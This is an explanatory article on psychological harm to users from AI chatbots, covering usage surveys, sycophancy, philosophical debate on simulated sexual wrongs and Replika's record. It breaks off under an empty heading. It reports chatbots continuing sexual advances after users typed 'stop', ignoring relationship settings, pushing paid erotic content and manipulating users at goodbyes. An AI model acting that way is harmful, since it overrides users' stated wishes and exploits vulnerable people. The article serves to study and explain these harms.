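# Psychological harm to users from AI chatbots, including sexualised and abusive role-play

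## What these chatbots are and what psychological harm means

An AI chatbot is a computer program that replies to written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. People use chatbots to look things up, write and code, and many also talk to them as friends, partners, counsellors or characters in a story. Some of these people suffer psychological harm, which may be an evening of distress after an unwanted sexual message, months of dependence, or a false belief that the user and chatbot have built up together. Several families have blamed a chatbot for a suicide.

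Researchers have studied psychological harm from chatbots for only a few years, and they often use the same terms for different products and different harms, which explains much of the confusion in the figures.

### Kinds of chatbot

A companion chatbot is one that a company sells, or that people mainly use, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, one of the oldest, offers the user a partner with a name, a face and an adjustable personality. Character.AI is a character platform, where users write and publish characters for others to talk to. Researchers usually group it with companion chatbots. Its characters range from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). A persona, which some sites call a "character card", is the written description of the character the chatbot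 should play, and role-play is a conversation in character. Companies build general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for many tasks, but some people also use them for companionship. A smaller group uses open-source tools instead of the companies' apps. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes hobbyists who use tools such as SillyTavern to run romantic role-play on their own machines with fewer restrictions.

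These categories overlap in practice. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) defines an AI companion as an application that prompts users to engage with it in an emotionally meaningful way, and notes that ChatGPT can serve as one. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, treats the distinction as meaningless for policy because the risks come from the underlying models and from design features that all these products share.

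That seems only partly right. JCOTS also cites a study of simulated mental health emergencies among adolescents, in which general-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots did so 22.2% of the time. Makers of products that use the same technology can differ a lot in how carefully they deploy it.

### How many people use them

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Forty-four percent used ChatGPT, while one in ten or fewer used Character.AI. In the same survey, 10% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Emotional support was a more common use among adults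 under 30, at one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they ask about a wider range of uses. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) finds that 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. That includes people who confide in ChatGPT or ask it about important life decisions. About a third of the 27%, or roughly 9% of adult internet users, consider the chatbot a friend. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. The daily figure is more useful for questions about dependence. Most of this use happens on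 ordinary assistants. By JCOTS's account of the institute's research, only 5% of the people who sought emotional support from AI used a product marketed for companionship.

Definitions affect the figures for teenagers even more. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, and about three in ten of all teenagers used them daily. ChatGPT was used by 59% and Character.AI by 9%. From the same survey, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, reported that 12% had sought emotional support or advice. Yet a few months earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) had published the widely quoted headline *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*.

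Both figures can be true. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, counted any digital friend or character that a teenager can text or talk with at will, including ChatGPT and Claude. Its figure therefore doesn't mean that three in four teenagers have an artificial girlfriend or boyfriend. The 9% for Character.AI doesn't reflect the company's decision to bar minors from open-ended chat, because Pew finished its interviews weeks before the announcement.

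Many children now start using chatbots well before their teens. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of American teenagers, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds and 36% of nine-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI.

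Dedicated companion apps have fewer users, but those users spend a long time on them. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) estimates that English-language companion apps have over 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users worldwide. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that Character.AI's chief executive gave an average of 80 minutes a day per user, which would be close to the figure for TikTok.

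### How a role-play reply comes about

Suppose someone writes a persona named Daniel, a jealous musician who adores the user and never admits to being a machine. A user opens a chat with Daniel and types that she is going out with friends tonight.

The software begins by assembling one long document. The company's instructions and the persona text usually come first, followed by the conversation so far. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so when a chat gets too long, the software drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. Many products also keep a separate memory of short notes about the user (her sister's name, the break-up in March) and paste the relevant ones into the document. Her new message goes at the end.

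The model then continues the document a fragment of a word at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software uses these probabilities to choose one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. With a persona like Daniel's and a message like hers, the text is much more likely to continue with sulking than with a wish for a pleasant evening. The reply will therefore probably be sulky, but the model need not feel jealous to produce it. Because the choice is partly random, the same message can get a mild answer one day and a nasty one the next. JCOTS points out that even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer.

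Each reply then becomes part of the document and influences the next reply. Once a scene has turned cruel, a cruel continuation becomes more likely. If the user types "stop", the word alone does not show whether she is speaking as herself or as her character.

A filter is a separate layer, often a smaller model, that scores text for forbidden categories such as sexual content involving minors or encouragement of self-harm. The company can run it on the user's message, on the reply before it appears, or on both, and can block the text, replace it or show a helpline number. A filter that scores messages one by one may allow every message in a scene that it would have blocked as a whole.

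### Why chatbots agree with their users

Prediction alone gives a system that will continue any text, helpful or not. To make it pleasant and useful, companies train it further on human approval, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. From many such choices a second model learns to give every reply a score, *r*. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

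$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Suppose raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. The formula gives flattery an advantage of about 0.4 points, and training pushes the chatbot towards the higher score, not towards a 60–40 mixture. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which limits the drift but does not eliminate it. A mild human preference for agreement can therefore become a strong, unintended tendency in the chatbot. This tendency to agree with, flatter and affirm the user is called sycophancy.

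*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, argues that training chatbots on approval steadily pushes them in role-play to continue whatever story the user begins, including stories of sexual violence. It also argues that companies probably reinforce abusive patterns in later models when they reuse chats as training data. The study infers both points from companies' public documents and measures neither. The first follows fairly directly from the training method, but the second depends on what each company keeps and filters out, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

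Sycophancy is also part of chatbots' appeal. JCOTS notes that an affirming chatbot feels less judgemental than a human listener. This can make it easier to talk about something shameful.

### Why people treat a chatbot as someone

A chatbot's agreement matters more because people often don't take it as the output of a machine. Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits and feelings to nonhuman things, is much older than language models. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple script that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, and he was horrified by how readily people credited it with understanding. Later research, which Pang and colleagues review, established that people apply human social rules to computers more or less by instinct.

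Companion products encourage that instinct with first-person speech, displays of emotion and even an indicator that the partner is "typing". Pang and colleagues consider simulated memory perhaps the most important feature, because it lets users believe in a shared past and plan a shared future. Their review also found that users experience these relationships as genuine while fully acknowledging that the partner is artificial. Notices that read "this is an AI" are a popular safeguard, but many of these users already know that.

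### Grades of harm and the evidence for them

"Psychological harm" can mean anything from a moment's discomfort to a death, and people arguing about chatbots easily shift from one meaning to the other. A working scale of five grades distinguishes them.

| Grade | What it looks like | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing distress | Fear, disgust or upset that fades within hours or days | Reviews, surveys, trials, chat logs in which the user voices it |
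| Lasting distress | Anxiety, shame or grief that persists for weeks | Repeated surveys, longer trials, interviews |
| Impaired daily life | Lost sleep, falling marks, withdrawal from friends or work | Surveys that measure functioning, medical records, accounts from family or school |
| Diagnosable disorder | A condition that meets clinical criteria, such as major depression | Clinical assessment, medical records |
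| Self-injury or death | Physical injury or suicide | Medical records, coroners' findings, documents in court filings |

The grades overlap, since most psychiatric diagnoses require marked distress or impairment. "AI psychosis", a common press phrase, is not a formal diagnosis. People do not necessarily go through the grades in order, and someone can reach the last one before anyone has noticed the earlier ones.

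Establishing that a harm occurred is also easier than establishing that a chatbot caused it. An app-store review can show that a person was upset, but reviewers select themselves, and nobody knows how many contented users stayed silent. Surveys of representative samples avoid that problem, but the experiences they count may not have caused harm. In Common Sense Media's survey, for example, 17% of young chatbot users had encountered something that they felt "wasn't OK" or was not meant for their age. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and they were lonelier than the rest, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the chatbot or the chatbot had made them lonelier.

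Chat logs record exactly what the chatbot wrote and when, which no one's memory can do. JCOTS describes a 2026 study of over 390,000 messages from 19 users. All 19 had reported severe psychological harm, so the study can reveal patterns within such cases but not how often they happen.

Trials come closest to showing cause, because researchers assign people to different chatbots and compare the results. In one trial of 3,000 people, also in JCOTS's review, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot reported being less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. But no ethics board would approve a trial expected to make people seriously ill, and suicide is too rare for a trial of that size to detect a difference.

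Medical records can supply a diagnosis and a date, but usually not the conversation. Court filings sometimes include both chat logs and a medical history, but the party that files them chooses what to include, and its account remains an allegation until a court rules. As a result, the method best suited to showing cause covers mainly the milder grades of harm, while the records of the most serious cases lack a comparison group.

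### Timeline

- November 2017: The company Luka releases Replika to the public.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: Replika removes erotic role-play, then restores it for existing users after an outcry that Pang and colleagues describe as a crisis.
- March 2023: A Belgian man dies by suicide after six weeks of growing dependence on a chatbot on the app Chai.
- October 2024: The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sues Character.AI.
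- October 2025: Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, as Bloomberg Government reports.
- November 2025: OpenAI faces five wrongful-death lawsuits, by JCOTS's count.
- March 2026: A new lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide.
- July 2026: The number of American states with new chatbot laws reaches 16.
- November 2026: Gallup publishes its 16-country survey of young people's friendships, online, offline and with AI.

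## How harm from a conversation differs from harm from content

Content harm comes from what a text, image or video contains. A photograph of real abuse, for example, is harmful whoever looks at it. Interaction harm arises from an exchange over time, and a single message read on its own may seem harmless. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for problems such as inappropriate attachment, manipulation and overreliance, which develop as a person keeps talking to a system.

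Harm from a conversation can escape notice in two ways. It can be compositional, meaning that each reply looks harmless but the repeated pattern does damage. For example, a single "I missed you" from a chatbot is friendly, but the same message every hour may harm a user who is trying to cut down. The harm can also be emergent, meaning that the behaviour appears only after several turns. Chatbots' claims to have feelings or a relationship, for instance, appear disproportionately late in a conversation, so a test that covers only the first reply will mostly miss them.

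Harm can build up over time from content as well as from conversation. As a precedent for cumulative harm, *Affective AI Safety* (2026) cites the suicide of a teenager to whom a recommendation system had shown thousands of pieces of self-harm material, without any conversation. If conversation is different, it must be for another reason, and writers on the subject point to five features: the chatbot addresses the user individually, adapts to what he discloses, makes him a co-author, builds trust over weeks, and has no human author or witness.

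### What each difference predicts

If being addressed matters, the same words should hurt more when they are aimed at the reader, and even polite words could hurt in the wrong circumstances. In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) give the example of an app that congratulates its user for walking zero steps. They also describe people who felt publicly shamed by a self-checkout machine, although they knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant to offend them. So people do feel addressed even by very simple machines. How much being addressed adds to the hurt is unknown, because these are people's own reports and include no comparison between being insulted and overhearing the same insult.

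The best evidence on whether adapting words to the person gives them more effect comes from political persuasion, and it mostly suggests that the gain is small. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which in most cases had instructions to change their mind on a political issue. Giving the model information about the person, such as their existing view and reasons for it, moved opinion by only 0.43 percentage points more than giving it none. No method of personalising added more than one point. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise notes that a strong generic message often persuades nearly as well as a personal one. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) considers the findings conflicting, since a personalised GPT-4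 was more persuasive than human opponents in another experiment.

None of these studies covers the case that worries people most, in which a chatbot hurts a user with something they confided. The studies used details that are not secret, such as party affiliation, and measured changes in opinion on issues such as tax. There is only weak support for the broad claim that personal details make every message more powerful. It remains plausible, but largely untested, that a chatbot can cause pain by repeating what a user has disclosed.

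Hackenburg's team made a more direct comparison for co-authorship by having some participants read a 200-word persuasive message and others hold a conversation. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another. In both cases, the difference between conversation and message was roughly three percentage points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

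That shows conversation persuades better than a short text, but the reason may be the amount of information rather than taking part. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and could contain far more material than 200 words. Across the persuasion strategies in the experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so ten extra claims could in principle account for the whole gap.

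The effect of trust is harder to test. If trust matters, the same message should affect a user more in the sixth month than on the first day, and some harms should be impossible on the first day. There is good descriptive evidence for the second prediction. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected Replika users' accounts of their companions' behaviour, including complaints that the companion had been unfaithful. One user felt deeply hurt and betrayed after the chatbot described sexual encounters with others, which would merely have seemed odd coming from a stranger. But no trial in this literature has delivered the same words to new and long-standing users, and studies of nine-minute conversations about politics cannot substitute for such a trial.

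A chatbot's insult has no human author or malice behind it, and the user usually knows this. Experiments on social exclusion strongly suggest that an insult can hurt even when no one meant it. In *How low can you go?*, Zadro and colleagues used a simulated ball game in which the other players stop throwing to the participant. Being left out by a computer hurt about as much as being left out by people. *Mobile Health Interventions*, a later paper that describes the work, adds that participants reported anger and a lower sense of belonging and self-esteem even when they knew that the other characters were following a prewritten script. In *How low can you still go?*, Pagliaro, Teresi and Ballone (2025) found that even watching a robot being left out affected people, and that they responded much as they did to the exclusion of a human. These were brief laboratory games, and they show passing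 distress at most.

A private chat has no bystander to say that it has gone too far, and no friend who was there and remembers it differently. The evidence that this matters comes mostly from contrast with places that did have witnesses, one of which is discussed below.

### One sentence in three settings

Take the sentence "Nobody else would ever put up with you."

When a husband in a novel says something abusive to his wife, the reader may wince or recognise her own marriage, but she can close the book. The line belongs to a character, and the writer included it to show what sort of man he is.

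If a stranger sends her the sentence online, it is now aimed at her and may spoil her evening. But the stranger knows nothing about her, so the sentence carries no information about her, and she can block him.

Finally, the sentence comes from Daniel, the jealous musician persona from the previous section. She has talked to him every night for six months. In March she told him about her break-up and said she was afraid of being hard to love, and the software stored a note of it. His replies are sulky whenever she mentions going out, and lately she has gone out less. Tonight she has plans again. The sentence now seems to come from the one listener who knows everything about her. It confirms the fear she confessed and gives her a reason to stay at home.

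The words are the same in all three settings. *Cyber-Rape and the Invisibility of Technology* makes the general point with a sermon, which is a different experience in church than on paper at home. This is a serious difficulty for a safety filter that scores each message on its own and blocks those above a threshold, because the harm also depends on what came before and who is reading. The sentence gets the same score, say 0.4, in all three settings. With a threshold of 0.5, it always gets through. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter blocks it in Daniel's case, but also blocks the husband's line in the novel and a good deal of ordinary drama. No threshold can separate these cases. Each sulky message from the earlier weeks would score even lower.

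A filter that read the whole conversation would do better, because it could detect the sulking and the note about the break-up, but it still would not measure *h*. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that finding manipulative language in a reply doesn't show whether the manipulation worked on the user. She may have written Daniel herself because she enjoys melodrama, and find the replies funny. For pages, her transcript could be the same as that of a woman who is slowly giving up her friends.

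Single-message tests are still useful. Once experiments with people have linked a pattern of wording to a measured harm, an inexpensive automatic test can search for that pattern, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend. But few such experiments exist. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues that a model can score well on safety benchmarks and still fail over many turns.

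### Two ways of sorting the harm

When the words alone don't identify the harm, researchers can look at what the chatbot was doing. Zhang and colleagues studied about 35,000 conversation excerpts that Replika users had posted on Reddit. They sort the chatbot's part in harmful exchanges into four roles, based on who started the harmful behaviour (initiation) and whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged or tolerated it (involvement).

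| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages or tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot starts it | Perpetrator: insults the user or makes unwanted sexual remarks | Instigator: brings up drug use or self-harm approvingly |
| User starts it | Facilitator: joins in or offers help when the user proposes something harmful | Enabler: cheers on, jokes about or fails to challenge the user's harmful idea |

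McGlynn and colleagues base their categories on violence against women and girls, but expect them to apply to other chatbot harms. In chatbot-driven abuse, the chatbot starts the abuse without particular prompting, for example by sending unwanted sexual messages. In chatbot-enabled abuse, it helps a user who wants to abuse someone else, for example by giving a stalker advice tailored to his victim. In chatbot-simulated abuse, the user starts an abusive scene and the chatbot acts it out with him. A chatbot can also normalise abuse by agreeing with misogynistic remarks or letting them pass, which has no specific victim and mostly harms the surrounding culture.

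Both schemes distinguish cases by who began the harmful exchange, and both count a chatbot's failure to object as a form of involvement. In the clearest case, Zhang's perpetrator is more or less the same as McGlynn's chatbot-driven abuse. Zhang's enabler corresponds fairly well to McGlynn's chatbot-normalising abuse.

Zhang and colleagues use the facilitator category both for a chatbot that helps a user bully a real person and for one that shares an imaginary joint with the user. McGlynn and colleagues separate enabling from simulating, which seems right, since only the bullying has a victim outside the conversation. The weakness in their account is the definition of chatbot-simulated abuse, which describes the scenes as harmful from the outset. They also avoid the word "role-play" because "play" suggests harmless fun. Whether such scenes do harm, and to whom, is a large part of what research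 still needs to establish.

Some cases fit neither scheme well. In one excerpt, a user begins a role-play by having his character fall to the ground. Replika responds with rapidly escalating violence, first lethal and then sexual, and the user is appalled. Zhang and colleagues classify the chatbot as the perpetrator, but although it introduced the violence, the user started the scene. The case doesn't quite fit chatbot-simulated abuse, because the user never asked for abuse, or chatbot-driven abuse, because he opened the scene. McGlynn and colleagues accept that one of their own cases, a notification in which a companion proposes some "fun" role-play, may be both driven and simulated. Classifying each turn instead of the whole conversation would resolve most of these cases, because it would record who introduced each element and whether the other side took it up or rejected it.

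That fix doesn't cover harms that involve no abusive act. A chatbot that answers a goodbye by hinting at something the user will miss, one of the tactics in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), can just about be classed as a perpetrator. But dependence can grow out of months of kindness. In a delusional spiral, the user and the chatbot both express the false belief, and it may be impossible to tell which of them first proposed it. When Replika withdrew erotic role-play in 2023, the company's decision caused the distress, rather than anything the chatbot did. Zhang and colleagues recognise part of this as relational harm, meaning damage to a user's other relationships or to his capacity to have them. They present it as a possible consequence for future research to examine, and none of the four roles is specific to it.

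### Games, interactive fiction and pornography

Many older media have some of the five features, so a fair test is to identify what remains specific to chatbots after accounting for those media.

| Medium | Addresses this person | Adapts to disclosures | Person co-writes | Trust over weeks | Human author or witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | No | No | No | Rarely | Author |
| Pornographic film | Rarely | No | No | Rarely | Makers and performers |
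| Interactive fiction | Often | Only to choices | Within set branches | Rarely | Author |
| Video game with scripted characters | Often | Only to choices | Within set rules | Sometimes | Author, sometimes other players |
| Online role-play with other people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Both |
| Companion chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Neither for most replies |

Of the five features, only the lack of a human author or witness sets companion chatbots apart from all the other forms compared. Games are the usual comparison because a player takes part, sometimes for hundreds of hours, and often does terrible things in the game. But in a conventional game, someone wrote each line and could have cut it, and a ratings board can inspect the result. The game also responds to button presses, not to what players disclose about their lives, such as a divorce. Interactive fiction is closer in form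 because it is all text and usually addresses the reader as "you", but every branch is written before the reader starts.

The comparison with pornography is legal as well as psychological. McGlynn and colleagues want the British government to consider restricting some abusive role-play, as it already restricts the possession of extreme pornography. The analogy works for a persona, a fixed text that a regulator can read, but less well for the scene that follows, because the user helps write it and there is no finished object to classify. The same difficulty arises in law over where a product's design ends and its expression begins. McGlynn and colleagues also suggest that immersive, personalised and active scenes may blur fantasy and everyday life more than other material does. The persuasion research gives a little support to the claim about active scenes and not much to the claim about personalised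 ones, and it did not measure sexual attitudes.

Role-play between people online is the closest comparison to talking with a companion chatbot, and differs only in that other humans take part. It also has a longer history, and the philosophical argument about simulated wrongs began there.

### Can a simulated wrong harm a real person?

In *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993), the journalist Julian Dibbell described an evening in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world where people typed what their characters said and did. A user whose character was called Mr. Bungle ran a program, a "voodoo doll", that could attribute actions to other people's characters. He used it to write sexual violence that two of these characters appeared to suffer and commit in a room full of onlookers, and the two characters' owners could only read it. One owner, a woman in Seattle, later told Dibbell that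 she had been crying as she typed her public complaint.

Nobody had physically touched anyone, and the characters were a few lines in a database. Dibbell concluded that what happens in such a place is "neither exactly real nor exactly make-believe" but still matters emotionally. Other people also stepped in, which a woman alone with a chatbot cannot count on. They threw Mr. Bungle out of the room, and when he carried on from elsewhere, an experienced user stopped him. Within days, about 50 people had called for his account to be deleted.

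The philosopher John Danaher, who had already surveyed the subject in *The Law and Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault* (2018), defends this intuition in *The Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault*. He argues that an act is a serious wrong if it violates someone's rights or if it causes, or could cause, more than trivial harm. By his standard, unwanted sexual interactions in virtual worlds are serious wrongs because they violate the target's sexual autonomy and can traumatise her. They are distinctive because people perform them through a representation, such as an on-screen character, instead of by physical contact.

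Danaher rejects the objection that virtual interactions aren't real, arguing that people already conduct much of their lives through representations. An email from a manager can change someone's job, and a remark in a chatroom can hurt. He also cites evidence from virtual reality, including experiments in which people stood on a platform about an inch high while a headset showed them a deep pit. Their bodies showed stress even though they knew they were safe. Perpetrators often raise the same objection. *Sex in the metaverse* (Clement, 2022) reports that after several users attacked Nina Jane Patel's character in a virtual world, she received messages telling her not to be stupid because it wasn't real.

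More recent writing puts more emphasis on physical sensation. *From Virtual Rape to Meta-rape* (2025) proposes the term "meta-rape" for sexual violence in immersive worlds, partly because headsets and touch-feedback devices make it so physical. Physical sensation may well make the harm worse, but LambdaMOO suggests that harm can occur without it. Its users had only text, as most users of companion chatbots do.

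Danaher mostly leaves artificial characters out of that argument, but the part about harm still applies to chatbots, because the user is as real as the woman in Seattle. The part about rights is harder to apply, because it requires someone to violate them, and a language model is a poor candidate. Danaher thinks that a character's designers can sometimes be responsible, and that in other cases there may be nobody suitable to blame. A user can therefore be harmed without anyone having wronged her in the ordinary sense. Her need for help doesn't depend on finding a wrongdoer, although the lack of one is difficult for a court.

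When the user is the aggressor and the victim is a character that feels nothing, no one else is present to be harmed, and the objection shifts from harm to the user's moral character. In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, Danaher argues for criminalising certain acts with sex robots even if they harm no person. In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he explained that performing such acts either expresses a desire for the real thing or shows a troubling insensitivity to what they mean in a society that has often belittled sexual assault. He draws on the philosopher Stephanie Patridge, who makes a similar case about games built around sexual violence. In his later chapter, he goes further, arguing that acting out such fantasies can corrupt a person's moral character, though he doubts that researchers can measure effects on behaviour. His claim therefore depends on a view of character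 that many readers will not share.

Dark role-play can also be defended as fiction. An adult who starts a dark scene knows it is invented, has chosen it, and hurts nobody else. Literature and film often depict murder and rape, and actors win prizes for playing killers. Danaher himself sets out much of this case. According to an old idea from the historian Johan Huizinga, games take place inside a "magic circle" where ordinary moral rules are suspended, which is why boxers don't face assault charges. Defenders can also argue that it is wrong to judge people by their fantasies, and that doing so has long led to harmless people being condemned. Few people apply the defence without limit. The philosopher Morgan Luck noticed that most people tolerate virtual murder but condemn virtual child sexual abuse, and that it is surprisingly hard to explain why. He named this puzzle the Gamer's Dilemma.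 Still, the defence is strong for adults and wholly invented characters, and objecting to someone's taste is not enough to defeat it.

Choosing to enter a fiction does not mean consenting to everything that happens in it, just as boxers agree to be punched but not to have their necks broken. The players in LambdaMOO had chosen to take part in a fiction, and many enjoyed sexual role-play there, but that did not entitle Mr. Bungle to write their characters' actions for them. Danaher makes the same point about BDSM, consensual sexual practice that can involve pain or domination. BDSM communities permit what looks like violence because the partners set explicit boundaries beforehand, and ignoring those boundaries is wrong by the communities' own rules. In consent-blind role-play, the system treats a refusal as another line of dialogue, so a user who chose the fiction may have no way to withdraw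 her consent from within it.

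## Unwanted sexual advances and verbal abuse by chatbots

Some people who download a companion chatbot for friendship find that it keeps making sexual advances. Others confide in one and get insulted. Both are forms of abuse by chatbots. The most detailed evidence concerns Replika between 2017 and 2023.

### How a chatbot comes to harass its users

A company can unintentionally train a chatbot to harass people. Many users of a romantic app enjoy erotic chat, and if the company trains its model on their conversations and ratings, the model learns to produce more of it. In Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, the computer scientist Afsaneh Razi says this probably happened at Replika, because companies train on their own users' data without screening out harmful exchanges. Razi infers this from the chatbot's behaviour, but Replika's chief executive has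 confirmed part of it. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) cites a Reddit post in which the chief executive said that by August 2021 the app ran on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that the company had adjusted using user feedback.

That feedback may come mostly from a minority of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of an app's 1,000 users want erotic chat and rate 50 replies a day each, while the other 800 want a friend and rate five each. The first group supplies 10,000 of the 14,000 daily ratings, or 71%. If the company trains one shared model on all the ratings equally, sexual advances will score well on average, and the model will make them to everybody. A user who dislikes an advance can vote it down, but her vote is one among thousands and may change nothing until the next round of training. Some Replika users complained that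 they had repeatedly voted down advances with no effect.

Saying "no" may not stop the advances either. In plenty of erotic fiction, one character's refusal makes the other pursue them more, and a model may continue a chat the same way. In one exchange that Zhang and colleagues collected, a user wrote "STOP" after an unwanted advance in role-play, and Replika replied by asking whether it should stop. A separate program could watch for refusals and end the scene, but McGlynn and colleagues found no sign of one in the public documentation for Replika or ChatGPT. Replika's classifier sorts messages as safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm, and has no label for withdrawn consent. The companies may have protections that they don't publish.

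Relationship settings should be a simpler protection because they record what the user wants before the chat begins, but Replika's sometimes failed. Users could choose a friend, a mentor, a sibling or a romantic partner. One reviewer picked "brother" to prevent flirting, and the chatbot flirted anyway. Some users had paid for the setting that the chatbot ignored. Even users who had chosen a romantic partner complained that the chatbot was far more sexually aggressive than they wanted. Luka, which makes Replika, hasn't explained these failures. If the software only added a line such as "you are the user's brother" to the text that the model continues, patterns learned in training could easily outweigh it.

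### Advances that sell subscriptions

Training can explain why a chatbot keeps flirting, but not why it asks users to pay to see a blurred photograph. Many reviewers described the same sequence, in which the chatbot turned romantic, sent a blurred sexual image and then showed an offer to subscribe. One person got the offer at the seventh message, with the chatbot saying it had missed them.

The sales technique was a design decision, since somebody had to build the software that created the image, blurred it and displayed the offer, even if Luka never intended it to reach people who had asked for a friend. The company's advertising also suggests that it used sexual content deliberately to sell Replika. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports that in 2023 Replika ran advertisements on Instagram and TikTok that promised "spicy selfies" and promoted the chatbot's erotic role-play. Namvarpour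 and colleagues found advertisements promoting flirtation and provocative selfies still running in the summer of 2024.

The paywall could also block people who needed to talk about sex to get help, even though the same app could push sexual content at users who didn't want it. The app apparently used simple keywords to detect conversations reserved for paying users, and one reviewer could not even mention a personal problem because it was partly sexual.

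### What Replika's reviewers reported

Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the American Google Play Store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped 51,730 that were either under six tokens (words or parts of words), which gave too little context, or over 68, which cost too much to process. A program that detects sentiment then picked out 35,105 negative reviews. The team had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judge whether each of these complained of unwanted sexual behaviour that left the reviewer feeling offended, humiliated or intimidated. It flagged 1,040. Two people read these and rejected 240 as false alarms, leaving 800.

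The human check removed the false alarms but could not recover complaints the model had missed. In a trial on 500 reviews, the model agreed well but not perfectly with the two readers (a kappa score of 0.80, where 1 is complete agreement). The length limit may have been a bigger problem. A description of months of harassment could easily exceed 68 tokens, so the study probably lost some of the fullest accounts.

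The researchers then sorted the 800 reviews by theme. A review could fall under several.

| Theme | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | | |
| Harassment without enough detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |
| Persistent advances despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
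| Failure of settings, votes or commands to stop it | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the acquaintance | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| **Concerns and reactions** | | |
| Privacy, or the app's effect on minors | 111 | 13.9% |
| Disappointed hopes of a platonic companion | 39 | 4.9% |
| Sexual behaviour that got in the way of support | 24 | 3.0% |
| Reviewer says they are a minor | 21 | 2.6% |
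| Criticism of the company | 21 | 2.6% |
| Earlier versions were better | 20 | 2.5% |

The largest group of reviews is the least informative, because the reviewers wrote little more than that harassment had occurred. About 37% of the other 483 reviews describe advances that continued after the user objected. Some of these users had told the chatbot that they were in a relationship, and others had repeatedly typed "no" or "stop".

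Complaints of harassment peaked at 2.97% of monthly reviews in December 2022 (the paper's text gives December 2023, evidently a misprint, since the data end two months before that). Replika's avatars had started sending selfies around September 2022. At first only female avatars sent erotic ones, but male avatars began to do so in December. Complaints fell considerably when Luka restricted the app's sexual features early the next year. This timing is decent evidence that product decisions drove much of the problem. The peak also came just before the main press coverage, so the reviewers weren't simply repeating headlines.

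The paper is less convincing on the role of the underlying model. It links rising complaints both to Replika's move to GPT-3 in 2020 and to its later return to a smaller in-house model, so it is hard to tell which was worse. Complaints had also begun in 2017, before Replika used either model.

### What the posted conversations contain

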